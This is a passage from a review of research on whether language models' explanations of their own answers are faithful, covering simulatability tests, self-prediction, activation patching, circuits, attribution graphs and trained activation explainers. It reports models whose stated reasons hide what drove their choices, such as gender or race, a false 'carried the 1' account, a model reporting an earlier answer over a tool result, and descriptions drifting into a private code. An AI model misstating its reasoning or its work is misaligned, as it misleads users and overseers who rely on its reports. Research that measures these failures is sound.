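The study covered 18 models from five families, including leading commercial models as of January 2026. The researchers used 1,000 pairs of cases from each of seven datasets. Six datasets were tables describing patients, employees, bank customers or people in a census, and the researchers turned these tables into short paragraphs. The seventh consisted of dilemmas for self-driving cars. Every question had two possible answers, and the results are averages over five predictors.

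Explanations from all 18 models helped the predictors, raising their accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. NSG ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%. The last column below gives the share of cases that Mayne and colleagues call highly misleading, in which all five predictors guessed wrong after reading the explanation.

| Reference model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG | Highly misleading |
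|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% | 5.8% |

Very small models explained themselves poorly, but beyond a modest size, larger models did not clearly do better or worse. Gemma 3 4B had the highest NSG, though it is far smaller than the commercial models. The subject mattered more than model size. Average NSG was 42.8% for diabetes and only 6.0% for the car dilemmas, where explanations from every Gemma 3 model made the predictions worse.

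The misleading share is a rough measure because it includes cases the predictors would have got wrong anyway and cases where the reference model's answer varied by chance.

### A principle that fails when the genders change

One of the misleading explanations concerned a car with failed brakes. It could continue into a concrete barrier and kill four men in the car, or swerve and kill four women crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 both chose the barrier. Claude cited the principle of not taking active measures to cause harm, and GPT-5.2 wrote that staying on course is generally better than swerving.

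The researchers then put the women in the car and the men on the crossing. The stated principles still implied hitting the barrier, but both models chose to swerve. The men died in both versions, and neither explanation mentioned gender. Each model answered each version only once, so chance may have played a part, but a reader who trusted the stated principles would have predicted both models' choices incorrectly.

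Mayne and colleagues conclude from their wider results that models mainly have trouble putting into words how they use the relevant features, even though such cases suggest hidden social bias. When models predicted income from census data, their explanations were more likely to mislead if the second person had a different education or occupation, while changes of race, sex or age made almost no difference to the rate. This average does not rule out bias in an individual decision. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted a high income for a white woman who had never married. Its explanation gave her executive job as the main reason and mentioned neither race nor marital status, but the model reversed its prediction when she was described as black and divorced.

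### Swapping in another model's explanation

The gains might not come from self-knowledge, because any sensible explanation could help by adding context or by reminding the predictor of the original answer. There is some evidence that reminding plays a part. Without an explanation, the predictors expected the answer to change far too often. One of them, gpt-oss-20b, predicted a change in 35.4% of the cases where the reference model kept its answer. With an explanation, this fell to 18.2%. Mayne and colleagues count the correction as a benefit, but any text that made the predictor more cautious about expecting a change would have a similar effect.

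To address this, they replaced each explanation with one written by a model from another family that had given the same answer. For example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave soon. GPT-5.2's explanation stressed her short time at the company, while Sonnet's stressed her low salary and junior position given her age and degree. Both models were also asked about a second employee, who had a higher degree and had been there longer. GPT-5.2 predicted that she would stay, and Sonnet that she would leave. All five predictors correctly predicted each model's answer about the second employee when they read that model's own explanation, but not when they read the other model's.

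On average, a model's own explanations did better in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of NSG. Mayne and colleagues infer that models have privileged self-knowledge, meaning information about themselves that an outside observer lacks. Some of the advantage could come from a model reading its own hidden reasoning, but there was also an advantage for the Gemma 3 models, which produce no hidden reasoning before they answer.

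The advantage of a model's own explanations over other models' explanations is small compared with the total gain. For the GPT-5 family, NSG was 35.9% with the models' own explanations and 31.7% with other models' explanations. Across the five families, other models' explanations achieved between 88% and 95% of the gain. Most of the NSG in the main results can therefore be explained without self-knowledge. The self-explanations could still be true, since two models that agree on an answer may also share the reasons for it.

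### Models that predict their own behaviour

The swap follows a design from *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024), which tested models' self-knowledge without asking for explanations. Models had to state a property of the answer they would give to a prompt, without first writing that answer. For example, a model might be asked for the second character of its output if it had to continue "Near the summits of Mount". A model that would write "Fuji" should answer "u".

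Without special training, the models predicted their own behaviour about as accurately as always guessing the most common answer would, so the researchers trained them on 30,000 questions about their own behaviour. They also trained other models on the same facts. On new datasets, Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o, generally the stronger model, predicted Llama's with 31.8%. GPT-4o predicted its own behaviour with 49.4% accuracy, and Llama predicted GPT-4o's with 36.6%. Extra training data did not close the gap.

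In a further experiment, the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on answers from a Claude model, with no further training on questions about itself. Its predictions then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7%, so it was not just repeating memorised facts.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates itself, internally computing what it would write and then extracting the property it was asked about. This would explain why the models failed to predict properties such as the sentiment of a film review they would write, since a whole review is too long to compute in one step. Models also had no advantage in predicting themselves on a question closer to explanation, which was whether a hint or a challenge such as "Are you sure?" would change the model's answer. Llama predicted this about itself with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted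 it about Llama with 76.5%.

Even a successful simulation would not amount to knowledge of how the model produced the answer. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) distinguishes privileged access from what it calls second-order computation, in which the model represents something about its own representations, such as that it reached an answer by guessing. Self-simulation requires only privileged access. A model can run the computation that leads to "Fuji" and report the second letter without representing anything about that computation.

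A model may also predict itself well because no other model is as similar to it. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested this with 21 open models. They compared the probabilities each model gave to the two sentences in a pair with its answer when asked which one was grammatical. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than similarity alone would predict, judging by how well they matched the probabilities of near-identical models, such as copies trained from a different random start. These models had not been trained to predict themselves, so the result does not refute Binder and colleagues.

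It does weaken the inference from the swapped explanations, because Mayne and colleagues took those explanations only from other model families. GPT-5.2's explanation may fit GPT-5.2 because the same learned habits produce both its verdicts and its reasons, in which case a closely related model's explanation might fit equally well. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) interprets the research similarly, concluding that models predict themselves better than others because they have access to their own learned abstractions, but that this does not show explicit awareness of their own processing.

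### Beyond two-answer questions about tables

Tables suit this test unusually well because their features are few and explicit, so an explanation that lists the important ones covers most of what could change. Mayne and colleagues reply that the method works on other data if a language model writes the second case and is told to keep it possible. They tried this on questions about social stereotypes, which still had fixed answer choices. The method transferred, but the gains were much smaller. NSG was 9.4% for Qwen 3 32B and 2.9% for Gemma 3 27B, compared with about 35% for both in the main study.

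The evidence is mixed when models give open answers. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) had three small models answer questions about a passage, and asked a predictor to predict the model's exact answer to another question about the same passage. Explanations written after the answer raised the predictor's accuracy by only 3 to 4 points. Naming the sentence that an attribution method ranked highest raised it by 10 to 17 points, and providing the model's chain of thought raised it by 18 to 24. However, Llama's chain of thought added 24 points when the predictor used it for Llama and still added 18 on average when the predictor used it for the other two models. Most of its value evidently came from helping the predictor with the passage, not from information about Llama.

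The most serious counter-evidence comes from ordinary conversations. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, used an automated investigator to find unexpected behaviour and test its causes by editing the prompt. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misdescribed a function in 26 of 30 attempts when its inputs were named "max" and "min", but only once in 30 when the names were neutral. Other models then predicted which edits would change the behaviour. Even when the researchers trained models to explain such behaviour, the explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

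Karvonen and colleagues also repeated the comparison between self-prediction and prediction by another model, using two 8-billion-parameter models, and found no advantage for self-prediction. The investigator had selected behaviour that looked odd, and a conventional reason is least likely to be the true one for such behaviour. Salary and job tenure, by contrast, probably do affect a model's guess about whether someone will quit. The two sets of results are therefore compatible, but someone who asks a model why it did something strange is in the same position as the investigator.

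### The gain that explanations leave unachieved

Even on the tables, the best explanations failed to correct nearly two-thirds of the predictors' errors. Some of these errors are due to randomness, since nobody can reliably predict a model that gives different answers to the same question. Mayne and colleagues estimated the limit this sets by asking two models each question many times and considering a hypothetical predictor that always predicted the most common answer. It would reach an NSG of 77.8% for Qwen 3 32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B, while the measured values were about 35%.

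The predictor may be part of the problem. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) found that language models often seem to solve the task themselves and make little use of the explanation. In one test on classifying people's occupations, an explanation that linked "dentist" to words like "teeth" and one that offered only academic vocabulary led to the same average score. Subtracting the predictor's accuracy without an explanation removes credit for what it already knew, but a good explanation will still look useless if the predictor ignores it.

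However, stronger predictors tended to gain less from explanations. In Mayne and colleagues' study, the two strongest gained about 5 points, while the other three gained 11 or 12. By the formula, explanations removed a little under a quarter of the errors for the two strongest and about a third for the others. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) reports the same pattern on yes-or-no questions, where the average gain fell from about 31 points with a weaker predictor to 15 with a stronger one. The study's 28 human participants gained only 2 points. An NSG therefore depends on the predictor as well as the explanation, and the figures from January 2026 would probably be lower with today's best models as predictors.

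### Prediction without a description of the process

An explanation can support correct predictions and still misdescribe the computation. When Claude claimed to have added 36 and 59 by carrying the 1, a reader who believed it would have predicted its other sums correctly, because any correct method gives the same totals. That explanation would not raise NSG, since the predictor can add without help, but a false explanation can raise it in other cases. Suppose a screening model favours long résumés but attributes its verdicts to the applicants' experience. Experienced applicants tend to have longer résumés, so the explanation would improve predictions about real applicants while naming the wrong cause. Using real cases keeps such correlations intact, although the limit of two changed features reduces the problem.

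Mayne and colleagues answer by comparing a self-explanation to LIME, whose linear model also predicts behaviour near one input. They think people value explanations mainly for showing how a model generalises to similar cases. This is a reasonable aim, but it is a weaker standard than Jacovi and Goldberg's, which requires an accurate account of the reasoning process. Hong and Roth separate the two standards more strictly, and do not claim that explanations that help prediction are faithful to the model's internal decision process.

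Mayne and colleagues claim less about reliability. They note that NSG is an average, so it may not give enough assurance where a single failure would be serious. They also leave open whether explanations would stay informative if a model had a reason to conceal its reasoning. Part of their case against discarding self-explanations is that tests which plant a misleading hint and check whether the model mentions using it become less informative as models learn to resist the hints. Tests that change something relevant to the question avoid this problem, because a model should always change its answer in response.

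## The view that explanations must be read from the model's mechanism

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies what computation a trained network performs, want explanations that an experiment can show to be wrong. They think an explanation should name something the model computes on the way to its output and predict how the output will change if someone alters it. For example, if a screening model favours long résumés, an explanation that cites experience may predict most of its decisions and still name the wrong cause. A researcher could test the explanation by altering only the model's representation of experience. If the decisions stay the same, the explanation is wrong, however well it predicted real cases.

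Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that a complete causal account of any network already exists in one sense, because researchers can write down every weight and activation. But that account doesn't help anyone understand the network. Geiger and colleagues want a simpler account that people can follow, and a way to tell whether it describes the network or merely sounds plausible. They are optimistic because researchers can measure and set every number in a network exactly, which nobody can do with a brain or an economy. Anthropic defends looking inside models by comparing them with people, since even neuroscientists do not know all the details of how their own brains work.

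### Copying an activation from one run into another

The central experiment is activation patching. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains it with the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model completes with "Rome". The researcher runs the model on a second prompt that differs in one respect, such as "The Louvre is in", and saves the activations. The researcher then runs the Colosseum prompt and replaces the activations at one chosen place, such as the output of the feed-forward block in layer 10, with those saved from the Louvre run. The later layers then compute as usual.

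Suppose the logit for "Rome" is normally 4 higher than the logit for "Paris" on the Colosseum prompt, and 4 lower on the Louvre prompt. If the patch brings the difference down to 0, the model has moved halfway to the other answer, so the patched activation carried some of the information about which landmark the prompt named. If the difference stays at 4, that information was somewhere else. As *PatchLens* (2026) notes, researchers normally sweep across many layers, positions and pairs of prompts.

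The second prompt determines what the experiment can find, because patching only reveals where the model represents the differences between the two prompts. Patching from an Italian version of the sentence shows where the model represents the language, and patching between "is in the city of" and "is in the country of" shows where it represents which fact to retrieve. Patching between two landmarks will not show where the model represents that the answer should be a place, since that is true of both prompts.

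The direction of the copying matters too. Suppose component C gives the right answer only if A and B both supply the right signal. Restoring A in a run on the wrong prompt does nothing, because B is still wrong, but breaking A in a run on the right prompt spoils the answer. If C needs only one of the two signals, restoring A fixes the answer, but breaking A does nothing because B still works. Heimersheim and Nanda describe restoring as a test of whether a component is sufficient, and breaking as a test of whether it is necessary. Even when done in both directions, patching one place at a time misses some interactions between two places, and *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) works out which ones for idealised cases.

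### Circuits, and how to judge one

Researchers can use patching to map a circuit, a part of the model's computation that they propose as the cause of a given behaviour. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) looked for the circuit that GPT-2 small uses to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.3% of such sentences.

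Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. A few late heads copied a name from earlier in the sentence into the answer. Other heads steered these away from "John", and others detected that "John" had appeared twice. The full circuit had 26 heads and made up 1.1% of all pairs of head and token position. They judged it by whether it was faithful (performs the task as well as the whole model), complete (contains every component the model uses for the task), and minimal (contains no irrelevant components).

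To run a circuit by itself, researchers knock out the rest of the model. Wang and colleagues replaced each activation outside the circuit with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names, which removes the information about who gave what to whom but keeps the grammar. Even in a tiny model, a circuit can meet some of the criteria and fail others. Suppose components A and B each pass the right name to C, and C writes the answer if it receives the name from either one. A fourth component, D, only tracks punctuation.

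| Proposed circuit | Faithful | Complete | Minimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, C | yes | no | yes |
| A, B, C, D | yes | yes | no |
| A, B, C | yes | yes | yes |

The circuit of A and C gets every answer right, so a researcher who checked only faithfulness would accept it. Knocking out A reveals what is missing. The whole model carries on, thanks to B, while the proposed circuit fails. (B is not redundant for the purposes of minimality, because it matters once A is gone.)

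GPT-2 small contains components like B. When Wang and colleagues knocked out the heads that normally copy the name, other heads that had not been copying it began to do so. The circuit the researchers proposed did much better than a cruder one that was also faithful, but it failed the hardest tests. "Faithful" has a weaker meaning here than when it describes an explanation, because a circuit can reproduce the model's output without containing everything the model would use to produce it.

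### Changing the explanation and the model in parallel

A list of important heads does not explain what they compute. Geiger and colleagues offer causal abstraction as a standard for such explanations. The researcher writes the explanation as a simple algorithm with named variables and states which part of the network corresponds to each variable. Changing a variable in the algorithm and making the corresponding change in the network should then give matching results.

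Their example is a network that receives four shapes as two pairs. It should answer "true" if both pairs match or neither does, and "false" if only one pair matches. The proposed algorithm checks each pair and then compares the two results. The test uses two inputs for which the answer is "false". In the first input (triangle, triangle, triangle, square), only the first pair matches. In the second (square, triangle, triangle, triangle), only the second pair matches.

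Suppose we run the algorithm on the first input but replace its result for the first pair with the one from the second input. Neither pair now counts as matching, so the output becomes "true". We can make the same change in the network by running it on the second input, saving the values of the neurons that are supposed to represent the first pair, and copying them into a run on the first input. If the algorithm describes the network, the network should also output "true", although it outputs "false" for both inputs without this change.

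The researcher repeats this with many pairs of inputs and counts how often the two agree. If $N_k$ is the network's output after the $k$-th swap, $A_k$ is the algorithm's, and $n$ is the number of swaps, then

$$\text{interchange intervention accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[N_k = A_k]$$

where $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the outputs agree and 0 if they don't. With three possible shapes there are 81 inputs, and 6,561 ways to choose the two for a swap. Geiger and colleagues built a network by hand to follow the algorithm, and it agreed every time. A table listing the right answer for all 81 inputs would also reproduce the network's normal behaviour perfectly, but it has no variable for the first pair, so it predicts nothing about the swaps.

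The measure gives a degree of faithfulness, as Jacovi and Goldberg asked, and the user can choose which inputs and changes to count. Someone concerned with safety might demand perfect agreement on certain inputs and tolerate errors elsewhere. It is harder to find the parts of the network that correspond to the algorithm's variables. When Geiger and colleagues trained a network on the shapes instead of building it, they could not tell from the weights whether it followed the algorithm. They found the match only after learning a rotation of the activations, because the variables did not line up with single neurons.

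### Rewriting activations as a few labelled directions

In a language model, one neuron typically responds to many unrelated things. The usual explanation is that the model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so each concept is spread over many neurons and the concepts overlap. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that tries to pull them apart. It rewrites an activation $h$ as a sum of directions $d_i$ drawn from a large learned dictionary:

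$$h \approx b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

Here $b$ is a fixed offset and $f_i$ is the strength of direction $i$, which is zero for nearly all directions on any given token. Training rewards an accurate sum and penalises the use of many directions. Suppose the dictionary contains $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, and the activation is $(1.2, 1.6)$. The first two directions together reproduce the activation with strengths of 1.2 and 1.6, while the third reproduces it alone with a strength of 2. A penalty on total strength therefore favours the third, which may represent a single concept that is hard to see in the two separate numbers.

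Researchers call these directions features. Features come without names, so a person or another model reads the passages in which a feature is most active and writes a label. Nothing in the training guarantees that a sensible label exists. Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a label may predict when a feature is active while describing something that merely accompanies it. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) made such a mistake in *Circuit Tracing* when they took an arithmetic feature to represent a sum ending in 5 because of the text that followed it. The feature actually represented adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9.

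### A replacement model and its graph

A sparse autoencoder describes the model's state at one point, but not how one state leads to the next. Ameisen and colleagues therefore trained a related network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the model's feed-forward blocks. Each of its features takes input at one layer and helps reproduce the output of the feed-forward blocks at that layer and every later one. Substituting these features for the original model's feed-forward blocks produces the "replacement model". For Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, the largest transcoder had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

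The replacement imitates the original model imperfectly. On a test that left out the easiest tokens, the replacement for a small 18-layer research model had the same most likely next token as the original half the time. To study one prompt, the researchers add the transcoder's errors back as a separate term and copy the attention weights from the original run, which makes the replacement's output identical to the original's on that prompt.

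With the attention weights fixed, features affect each other in a simple way. If feature $s$ has activation $a_s$ and its connection to feature $t$ has weight $w_{s\to t}$, its contribution to $t$ is

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t}$$

and the total input to $t$ is the sum of all such contributions, including those from the error terms. An attribution graph draws the features as nodes and the contributions as arrows, from the words of the prompt to the output. (The graphs described earlier for tracing written reasoning share the name, but they connect pieces of text.) Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a program removes the least influential parts. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and the behaviour explained by 20%. Researchers then group similar features by hand.

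The finished graph is a hypothesis about the original model, since the replacement model might compute the same output in a different way. To test it, researchers suppress or boost a group of features in the original model and see whether other features and the output change as the graph predicts.

### From Dallas to Austin by way of Texas

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied these tools to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". A person would first work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital. The model might do the same, or it might have memorised the completion from similar sentences in its training data.

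The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, while the word "capital" activated features that lead the model to name a capital. Together these activated features for saying "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues settled on the labels and groups before suppressing each group in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left the features for naming a capital largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for naming a capital made the model continue with something other than a capital.

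The researchers then collected the California features that were active when the prompt named Oakland instead of Dallas. When they suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". Geiger and colleagues describe this kind of test. The explanation contains a variable for the state, and setting it to California predicts "Sacramento", an answer that neither "Dallas" nor a memorised sentence about Dallas would produce. For this reason, Šekrst and Geld treat the case as the best available standard, though they caution that the changed features belong to the transcoder rather than to the model itself.

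The graph also contained arrows running directly from Dallas to Austin, so a shortcut operated alongside the two-step route. A complete explanation of the answer therefore has to include both reasoning and recall.

### Adding 36 and 59

In the same work, a Claude model found the rough size and the last digit of 36 plus 59 separately. On the size path, features for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 activated a feature for a sum near 92. On the last-digit path, a feature acted like an entry in an addition table, where a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The two paths combined to activate features for 95.

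When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a final 6, the rest of the last-digit path became inactive, but the features for a sum near 92 stayed mostly active. The model answered 98, as if it were adding 9 to 9 in the last place. This pattern did not always hold, since suppressing the features for a final 9 gave 91 instead of 92. Suppressing the features for the numbers' rough sizes weakened the size path but did not affect the last digits.

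Lindsey and colleagues also found the table entry for 6 and 9 active outside arithmetic problems, when the model was completing a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* with the year 1995. The year before the journal's founding was 1959, and 1959 plus 36 is 1995. When they replaced the entry with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

In the conversation where the model claimed to have carried the 1, the graph for its answer contained the same features as before. The claim is partly fair, since the model did combine the 6 and the 9. But in the school method the tens digit depends on the carry, and the researchers found that the model estimated the total without using the last digits.

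Predictions of the effects of these interventions based on the model's account would therefore be wrong, and Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model has a skill without insight into it. But one case cannot show how often this happens. The model had to describe a procedure, which is harder than naming a factor such as an employee's salary or age, as the models tested by Mayne and colleagues did. It also answered before explaining, so the case does not show whether steps written out before an answer would be accurate. Addition is also unusual because it has a textbook method that appears in many written explanations. A model asked why it rejected an applicant has no such standard method to recite, though it may repeat other familiar explanations.

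### What the methods cover and cost

The Dallas and addition cases are successes that Lindsey and colleagues chose to present. In March 2025 they reported that their graphs gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they had tried, and that even in those cases the graphs captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. One gap arises because the method holds the attention weights fixed. On a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly chose option B, 1945. The graph traced the answer to a feature for text following "(b)" but left out how the model knew that 1945 was right. In another case, the request was for malware and was written in scrambled capitals. The graph was almost entirely error terms near the start, so nobody could trace why the model refused.

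Ameisen and colleagues estimated that training a transcoder for a 2-billion-parameter model would take about 210 hours on a single H100, a chip widely used for AI. For a 9-billion-parameter model, with more features and more training text, they estimated about 3,844 hours. This training happens once per model, but a person must then interpret a graph for every prompt. Lindsey and colleagues found that a trained reader could usually understand a graph within one to two hours, with extra time for the experiments that check it. Šekrst and Geld accept the method in principle but argue that it does not scale, because a production model has millions of features and people use it billions of times a day.

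Developers nevertheless use parts of this toolkit to examine models before release. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) describes the interpretability team's usual procedure with sparse autoencoders. The team finds conversations in which a model behaves worryingly and looks for features active in them, such as features for distress or for noticing that the conversation is a test. It can then monitor other conversations for the same features, or build an attribution graph to investigate further.

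Even a short conversation can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, and many concern syntax or the choice of a particular word. For the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the team compared contrasting prompts to isolate the relevant groups of features. It has since tried averaging activations over a whole turn before training the autoencoder. In one test, a 7-billion-parameter model wrongly answered that 95 is the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The features learned without averaging concerned digits and arithmetic, while those learned with averaging included one for wrong answers to number puzzles.

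A language model acting as judge preferred the averaged features 77% of the time as a full description of a turn. They were less useful for identifying their source turn among ten, with 74% accuracy against 95%, because they lose specific words and phrases. Anthropic presents these results as preliminary.

Attribution graphs can also help check other methods. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a problem first investigated in the audit of Opus 4.6. The model ignored a software tool's result and reported an answer it had worked out earlier. A newer method that puts activations into words suggested this explanation, and attribution graphs supported it.

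In these uses, the investigators already had a suspicious conversation and wanted to know what caused it. Showing that a model has no hidden problem is much harder. Lindsey and colleagues warned in 2025 that their method would very likely miss the computation that mattered for safety, so finding nothing would be only modest evidence that a model was safe.

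## The view that models can be trained to describe their own internals

Self-explanations are easy to read, but ordinary training doesn't involve checking them against the model's computation. Attribution graphs describe that computation but are slow to read. Some researchers therefore train models to describe activations in plain language, and score the descriptions during training against facts about those activations. If this works, someone who asks why a screening model rejected an applicant will get a few sentences from a model that has learned to describe activations accurately.

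Nobody has a list of correct descriptions of a model's internals to train on, so researchers either derive them from experiments on the model or find a way to score a description without knowing the correct one.

### Experimental results as training targets

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, the researchers run an experiment on one model, the target, which stays fixed, and write the result as a sentence. They then train a second model, the explainer, to produce that sentence without running the experiment. When the explainer starts as a copy of the target, the paper loosely describes this as a model explaining itself.

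The paper used three experiments. In the first, the explainer receives a direction in activation space in place of a word embedding and describes the text that activates this direction, such as "city names". The correct answers are existing labels for sparse autoencoder features. The second uses activation patching. The explainer predicts whether inserting an activation from "Rome is the capital of" while the target model processes "Paris is the capital of" will change the target's answer, and if so, to what. In the third, a multiple-choice question ends with a hint such as "Hint: B", and the explainer predicts how the target would answer without it.

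The researchers can check predictions about an experiment by running it. They scored the descriptions in two ways. First, a language model judged how closely each description matched the existing label, and this judge agreed with people 81% of the time. Second, another language model, called a simulator, read the description and predicted how strongly the direction would respond to each word of a text. The second score is the correlation between the simulator's predictions and the real responses.

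| Task | Target | Trained copy of the target | Trained different model | Untrained copy of the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describe a feature (judge's score) | Llama 3.1 8B | 76.2 | 70.3 | 40.1 |
| Describe a whole activation (simulator's score) | Llama 3.1 8B | 49.7 | 21.1 | 43.3 |
| Predict the result of patching (% exactly right) | Qwen 3 8B | 64.0 | 54.1 | 5.0 |
| Predict the effect of removing a hint (% exactly right) | Qwen 3 8B | 83.4 | 58.1 | 8.9 |

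The different model is Qwen 3 8B in the first two rows and Llama 3.1 8B in the others. The trained copy scored higher in every comparison. On whole activations, which were not part of the training, even the untrained copy beat the different model after training. Using a larger model did not make up for the difference. Llama 3.1 70B scored 33.8 on whole activations, even after the researchers fitted a mapping between its activations and the target's. But Llama 3 8B, an earlier relative of the target, scored 49.3, practically the same as the target's own copy. The advantage therefore seems to come from having activations similar to the target's, and a close relative has it too.

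Copies also needed less training data, which matters because labels are expensive to produce. With 0.8% of the training features, the copy of Llama reached between 71% and 89% of its final scores, while Qwen reached between 24% and 66% of its own.

An explainer of this kind can learn only what another method has already found, and it also learns that method's mistakes. The existing feature labels scored slightly worse on the simulator's measure than the explainer's own descriptions. More than a third of the patching predictions were wrong in some respect. The paper recommends checking such explanations against more rigorous techniques when the stakes are high.

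### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about the activations of another model. The user copies the activations into the oracle's input and adds a question, such as whether the text has a positive sentiment. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained oracles on about a million examples. Some questions were about the instructions in a model's prompt, and others were yes-or-no questions about a text. The rest were about the words just before or after the activation, and these needed no separate labeling because the answers are in the text itself.

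One test used models trained to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses the model's internals. The oracle had not been trained on activations from models with this kind of fine-tuning.

However, oracles often guess wrong, and *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation of Language* (2026) found that the confidence they express in writing is a poor guide to whether an answer is correct. The question can also lead an oracle toward a particular answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles, simple rewordings of a question raised or lowered the scores by about 10%. When asked about a request to bypass electronic locks, one oracle invented a reason involving memorable brand names.

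An oracle might also recover the input text from the activation and answer from that, which would tell an employer nothing beyond what is in the résumé. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* by rebuilding the text from the activation and answering questions from the rebuilt text. On half of the tasks they took from an earlier method, this did as well as reading the activation directly. The secret words are some evidence against this explanation, since they never appear in the text.

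### From an activation to English and back

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced natural language autoencoders in May 2026. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and then tries to reproduce it. Here the input is an activation, and the compressed form is an English description of it. A description counts as good if a second model can rebuild the activation from it, so the method needs no labels or questions.

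The two parts both start as copies of the target model. The verbalizer receives one activation in place of a word in a fixed prompt, and writes a description of it in four or five short pieces. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from. It reads the description without seeing the activation, and a learned linear adjustment turns its own activation at the last token into a guess at the original. If $h$ is the original activation, $z$ the description and $\hat h(z)$ the guess, training minimises the average squared distance between the two:

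$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat h(z)\rVert^2$$

The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained, or FVE. With $\bar h$ as the average activation,

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2}$$

A reconstructor that ignores the description and always guesses the average has a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 0, and a perfect reconstructor has an FVE of 1. If guessing the average gives an error of 0.50 and the reconstructor's error is 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.70.

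Plain copies of the model can't learn this from scratch, because the verbalizer has never processed an activation in place of a word and writes nonsense. To give them a warm start, the researchers show Claude Opus 4.5 many snippets of text and ask what a language model would be thinking about at the end of each one. The replies are in effect summaries of the snippets. The verbalizer then learns to write the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. This typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

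The next stage, reinforcement learning, no longer uses the summaries. The verbalizer describes an activation, the reconstructor tries to reproduce the activation from that description, and the verbalizer receives a higher reward when the reconstruction is closer to the original. In the versions for open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, and training makes those that scored better than the others more likely. Meanwhile, the reconstructor is trained by ordinary regression to predict the original activations from the same descriptions.

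This reward would be just as high if the descriptions were in a private code that only the reconstructor could decode. In early runs without the warm start, some descriptions degenerated into garbled text while the FVE rose. To prevent this, a Kullback–Leibler divergence penalty lowers the reward as the verbalizer's next-token probabilities move away from those it had after the warm start. The researchers also tested for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to rely on the ordinary meaning of the words.

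The finished autoencoders for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. For the open model Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 H100 chips. The verbalizer writes about 500 tokens for every activation it reads, so applying it to every token is impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens.

### Changing "rabbit" to "mouse"

In one published case, a couplet begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and Claude Opus 4.6 completes it with a line ending in "rabbit". The descriptions already mention a rabbit at the line break, before the model writes the second line, which suggests that it has planned the rhyme.

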